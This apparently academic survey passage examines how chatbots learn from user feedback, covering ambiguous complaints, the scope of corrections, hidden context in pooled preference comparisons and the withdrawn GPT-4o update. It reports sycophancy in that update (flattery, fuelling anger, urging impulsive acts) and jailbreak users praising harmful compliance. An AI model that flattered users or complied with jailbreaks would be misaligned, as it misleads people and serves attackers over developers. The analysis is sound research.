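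Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, show why it is hard to tell a complaint from a further request. They had 1,058 people chat with 20 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and privately note what they were thinking. Excluding first messages, about 76% of user messages extended the previous task and only 4% retried it. An extension can hide a complaint, so complaints may be more common than the 4% suggests. One person planning a trip to a conference received a standard checklist and asked for a structured breakdown. Her message looked like a further request, but she wrote in her private note that the checklist was generic and had overlooked the conference.

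### Turning labels into training data

The simplest way to use the labels is to train a model to imitate the answers that people praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with about 8,400 praised answers and three small models. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained as chatbots, so almost any chat data might have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on random answers instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the gap was four and six points. Choosing praised answers therefore helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from training on any conversations.

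Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS data, these requests were also of lower quality, because many came from users trying to *jailbreak* the chatbot, or trick it into giving harmful help, who thanked it when it complied. A classifier that labels such a message as praise identifies the mode correctly, but the user's objective conflicts with the developer's.

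Shi and colleagues built comparisons out of complaints instead:

1. Find a message that expresses dissatisfaction, and mark the answer before it as the worse one.
2. Ask GPT-4 to summarise what the user wanted.
3. Ask GPT-4 to answer again with that summary as an instruction, plus a reminder to be safe, and mark the new answer as the better one.

The person never saw the second answer, so she never made this comparison. Models trained on the resulting data improved on standard tests. A small model called Phi 3 rose from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. It reached 30.5% when trained on comparisons that GPT-4 had made without any user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better on two of the four measures when trained on the data without user feedback. GPT-4's answers seem to account for most of the improvement.

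Liu and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to users' requests, with or without the user's complaint as input, and trained two older models on those answers. The table gives the scores for the WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
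|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions, but clearly worse results than ignoring it on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows precise instructions less closely. This could happen in the pasta example if the learner treats "Make it vegan" as a correction, because it would then train the model to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe.

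### Which corrections should apply to everyone?

The mode of a message therefore includes its scope, meaning whether it applies only to the user who sent it or to everyone who asks the same question. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to judge which complaints should change the answer for everyone. The model selected only 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgements. On this estimate, a learner that applies every complaint to everyone is wrong about half the time, even if it recognises complaints perfectly.

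*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes a simple filter. Its prompt tells a language model to extract only feedback on the original question and to ignore small talk and new questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, go further and split each message into parts, since one message may contain a correction, a preference and a new request. They start from the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request, and sort each part by comparing it with that set:

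- A part is a *fix* if every fully satisfactory answer would have the property it asks for, such as getting a fact right.
- It is a *refinement* if only some of them would, such as an explanation that uses a cooking analogy.
- Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, teaches the model nothing.

By this test, "Make it vegan" is a fix if the person had already said she was vegan, and a refinement if she hadn't. Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Refinements train a second component, which checks whether the draft answer to each new request needs a change. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a misread scope. But the system assigns each part a single label instead of keeping a probability for each label, and the labels come from the same language model that the system is meant to improve.

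### When comparisons hide their criterion

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks one. Although the feedback mode seems clear, raters may judge by different criteria. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but isn't available to the reward function. Hidden context includes who the rater is, which instructions she received, and whether she judges clips by regret or by summed reward.

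The researchers prove what happens when a learner pools such comparisons and fits the Bradley–Terry model. It ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting:

Borda count of A = the average, over the other options, of the probability that a rater prefers A.

The proof assumes that raters see every pair equally often. The learner then adjusts each option's score until its predicted average win rate matches the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the options in the same order as the observed win rates. (In practice the learner also applies a small penalty to large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

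Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and there are three possible answers: full instructions, a general explanation of how locks work, and a curt refusal. Raters who judge helpfulness make 60% of the comparisons and rank the answers in that order. Raters who judge harmlessness make the other 40% and rank the explanation first, the refusal second and the instructions last.

| Answer | Wins against instructions | Wins against explanation | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
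|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks the explanation first, although 60% of raters prefer the instructions to it. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for the explanation, 1.24 for the instructions and 0 for the refusal, so the learner predicts that raters will prefer the explanation to the instructions 58% of the time. If the designer leaves out the refusal, which no rater ranks first, it ranks the instructions first instead. The learner's top answer therefore depends on which bad answers the raters saw.

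Raters can exploit this. If the raters who judge helpfulness pretend to prefer the refusal to the explanation, the explanation's Borda count falls to 40% and the instructions win with 60%.

These comparisons also don't show how strong people's preferences are. When raters choose between the instructions and the explanation, the instructions win 60 to 40 whether the raters who prefer the explanation consider the instructions mildly irresponsible or catastrophic. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, however many there are. Pooling is harmless in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

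The researchers tested their ideas on a data set from Anthropic, an AI company. In half of it, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and in the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward functions on each half and on both together, without labelling which half each comparison came from. They checked how often each function scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it agreed with human raters about helpfulness.

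| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score in the last row comes from the researchers' method, which learns a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. Raters with different criteria disagree about replies that are helpful but harmful, so those replies have wide ranges. The cautious score is near the bottom of each reply's range, which penalizes replies with wide ranges. The method can also detect unlabelled differences in raters' criteria. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data.

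This is good evidence that pooling criteria contributes to jailbreaks, although the researchers tested only reward functions, not chatbots trained on them. The method can't identify which criterion produced a given comparison. A designer who had kept the labels could train separate reward functions for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

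In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it aimed to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

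ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI said that one update to ChatGPT added another reward signal based on these clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

The account establishes that OpenAI used the clicks as reward and considered them a likely contributor to the sycophancy, but not that they caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part". It published no results for versions of the model with one change removed, no weights for the reward signals and no measurements of sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on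 the subject, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two posts don't make clear how much more the clicks counted in this update than before.

The account is more informative about why OpenAI failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them.

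### One click, two readings

A thumbs-up can mean that the person enjoyed the answer or that she judges it to be good. These often coincide, but they can separate when someone asks for an opinion on her business plan. Suppose one answer flatters her and another points out a serious flaw, and that people click thumbs-up at these rates:

| What the click means | Flattering answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
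| "I enjoyed this" | 90% | 50% |
| "This is a good answer" | 40% | 80% |

If 60% of people click to show enjoyment, the flattering answer gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time and the honest one 62%. A learner that treats every click as a judgement of quality will rank the flattering answer higher, and more clicks will make it more confident in that ranking. In this example, the flattering answer gets more thumbs-ups whenever more than half of people click to show enjoyment.

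The totals don't reveal the learner's mistake, because rates of 70% and 62% could also come from people who all judge quality and think the flattering answer is slightly better. The same kind of ambiguity arises with the person at the junction, whose pointing could be an instruction or a warning.

The click isn't necessarily a mistake on either reading, since the person may have enjoyed the flattery. She may also be unable to judge the answer's quality yet, because the flaw in her plan will show only once the business is running. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help with the delay. But later signals can be ambiguous too. For example, someone may keep coming back because the chatbot is useful or because it flatters her.

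### Can a more capable model work out what people mean?

One could reasonably object that only crude classifiers have these problems, and that a model with a good command of language can infer intent from context, as people do. The low accuracies reported above do come from older models. Chatbots also often respond sensibly to a complaint within the same conversation, which would be hard to do without understanding it.

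*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) builds a training method on this ability. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The model calculates the probability of each word in its original answer, both with and without the user's reply in its context. Training then shifts the model's probability for each word in the direction that the reply shifted it. The method needs no list of modes. If the user changed the subject instead, the probabilities would in principle barely change, so the model would learn little from the reply.

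Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that models can use feedback. They took 500 good answers and had a language model write four faulty versions of each one, each with a different kind of error, along with feedback explaining the error. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, repaired 86% of the 2,000 faulty answers without the feedback and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 43% without it and 78% with it. Even telling the models only that something was wrong helped. But the feedback was always correct and always about the answer, so the experiment doesn't test the problem of undeclared modes.

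The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, where Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89%. This result is weaker because a revision counted as a success if an automatic judge decided that it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written by a model that had seen the complaint. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on these data, with a kappa of 0.24.

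The same experiments provide evidence against relying on the model's understanding. For the artificial cases where Gemini had repaired the error only with the help of feedback, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better, without showing it the feedback. It chose the repaired answer only 55% of the time. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions. It chose correctly in 88% of the cases where it could repair the error without help, but in only 72% of those where it had needed feedback. A model that interprets feedback using what it already believes is therefore less reliable on the errors it needs feedback to repair.

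This finding also casts some doubt on the disappointing results for training on complaints, which also came from automatic judges. In a direct comparison on the LMSYS data, Liu and colleagues found that answers written with the complaint in view beat fresh answers only 19% of the time when the judge wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% when it was. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to rate the answer that met the user's wishes higher until they gave it a checklist of those wishes. But a judge that overlooks improvements can't explain why Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. To explain that drop, the judge would have to rate worse answers higher, which is possible but nobody has shown it for that test.

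In a more direct test of inference about users, Jin and colleagues report that leading language models have difficulty inferring people's private thoughts from the conversation. They also report that giving a model those thoughts improved its predictions of what users did next by 41.7% in relative terms. The participants were paid to record their thoughts, which may have made them more reflective than usual, but the result still suggests that people leave out much of what a learner would need to know.

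More capable models will probably be better at recognising a complaint and judging how widely it applies. They may also infer from the conversation why someone clicked, for example if she has just asked for encouragement. But if she would have typed the same words and clicked the same button for either of two reasons, the model has to rely on its assumptions about people like her. Training on more clicks of the same kind won't show whether those assumptions are right.
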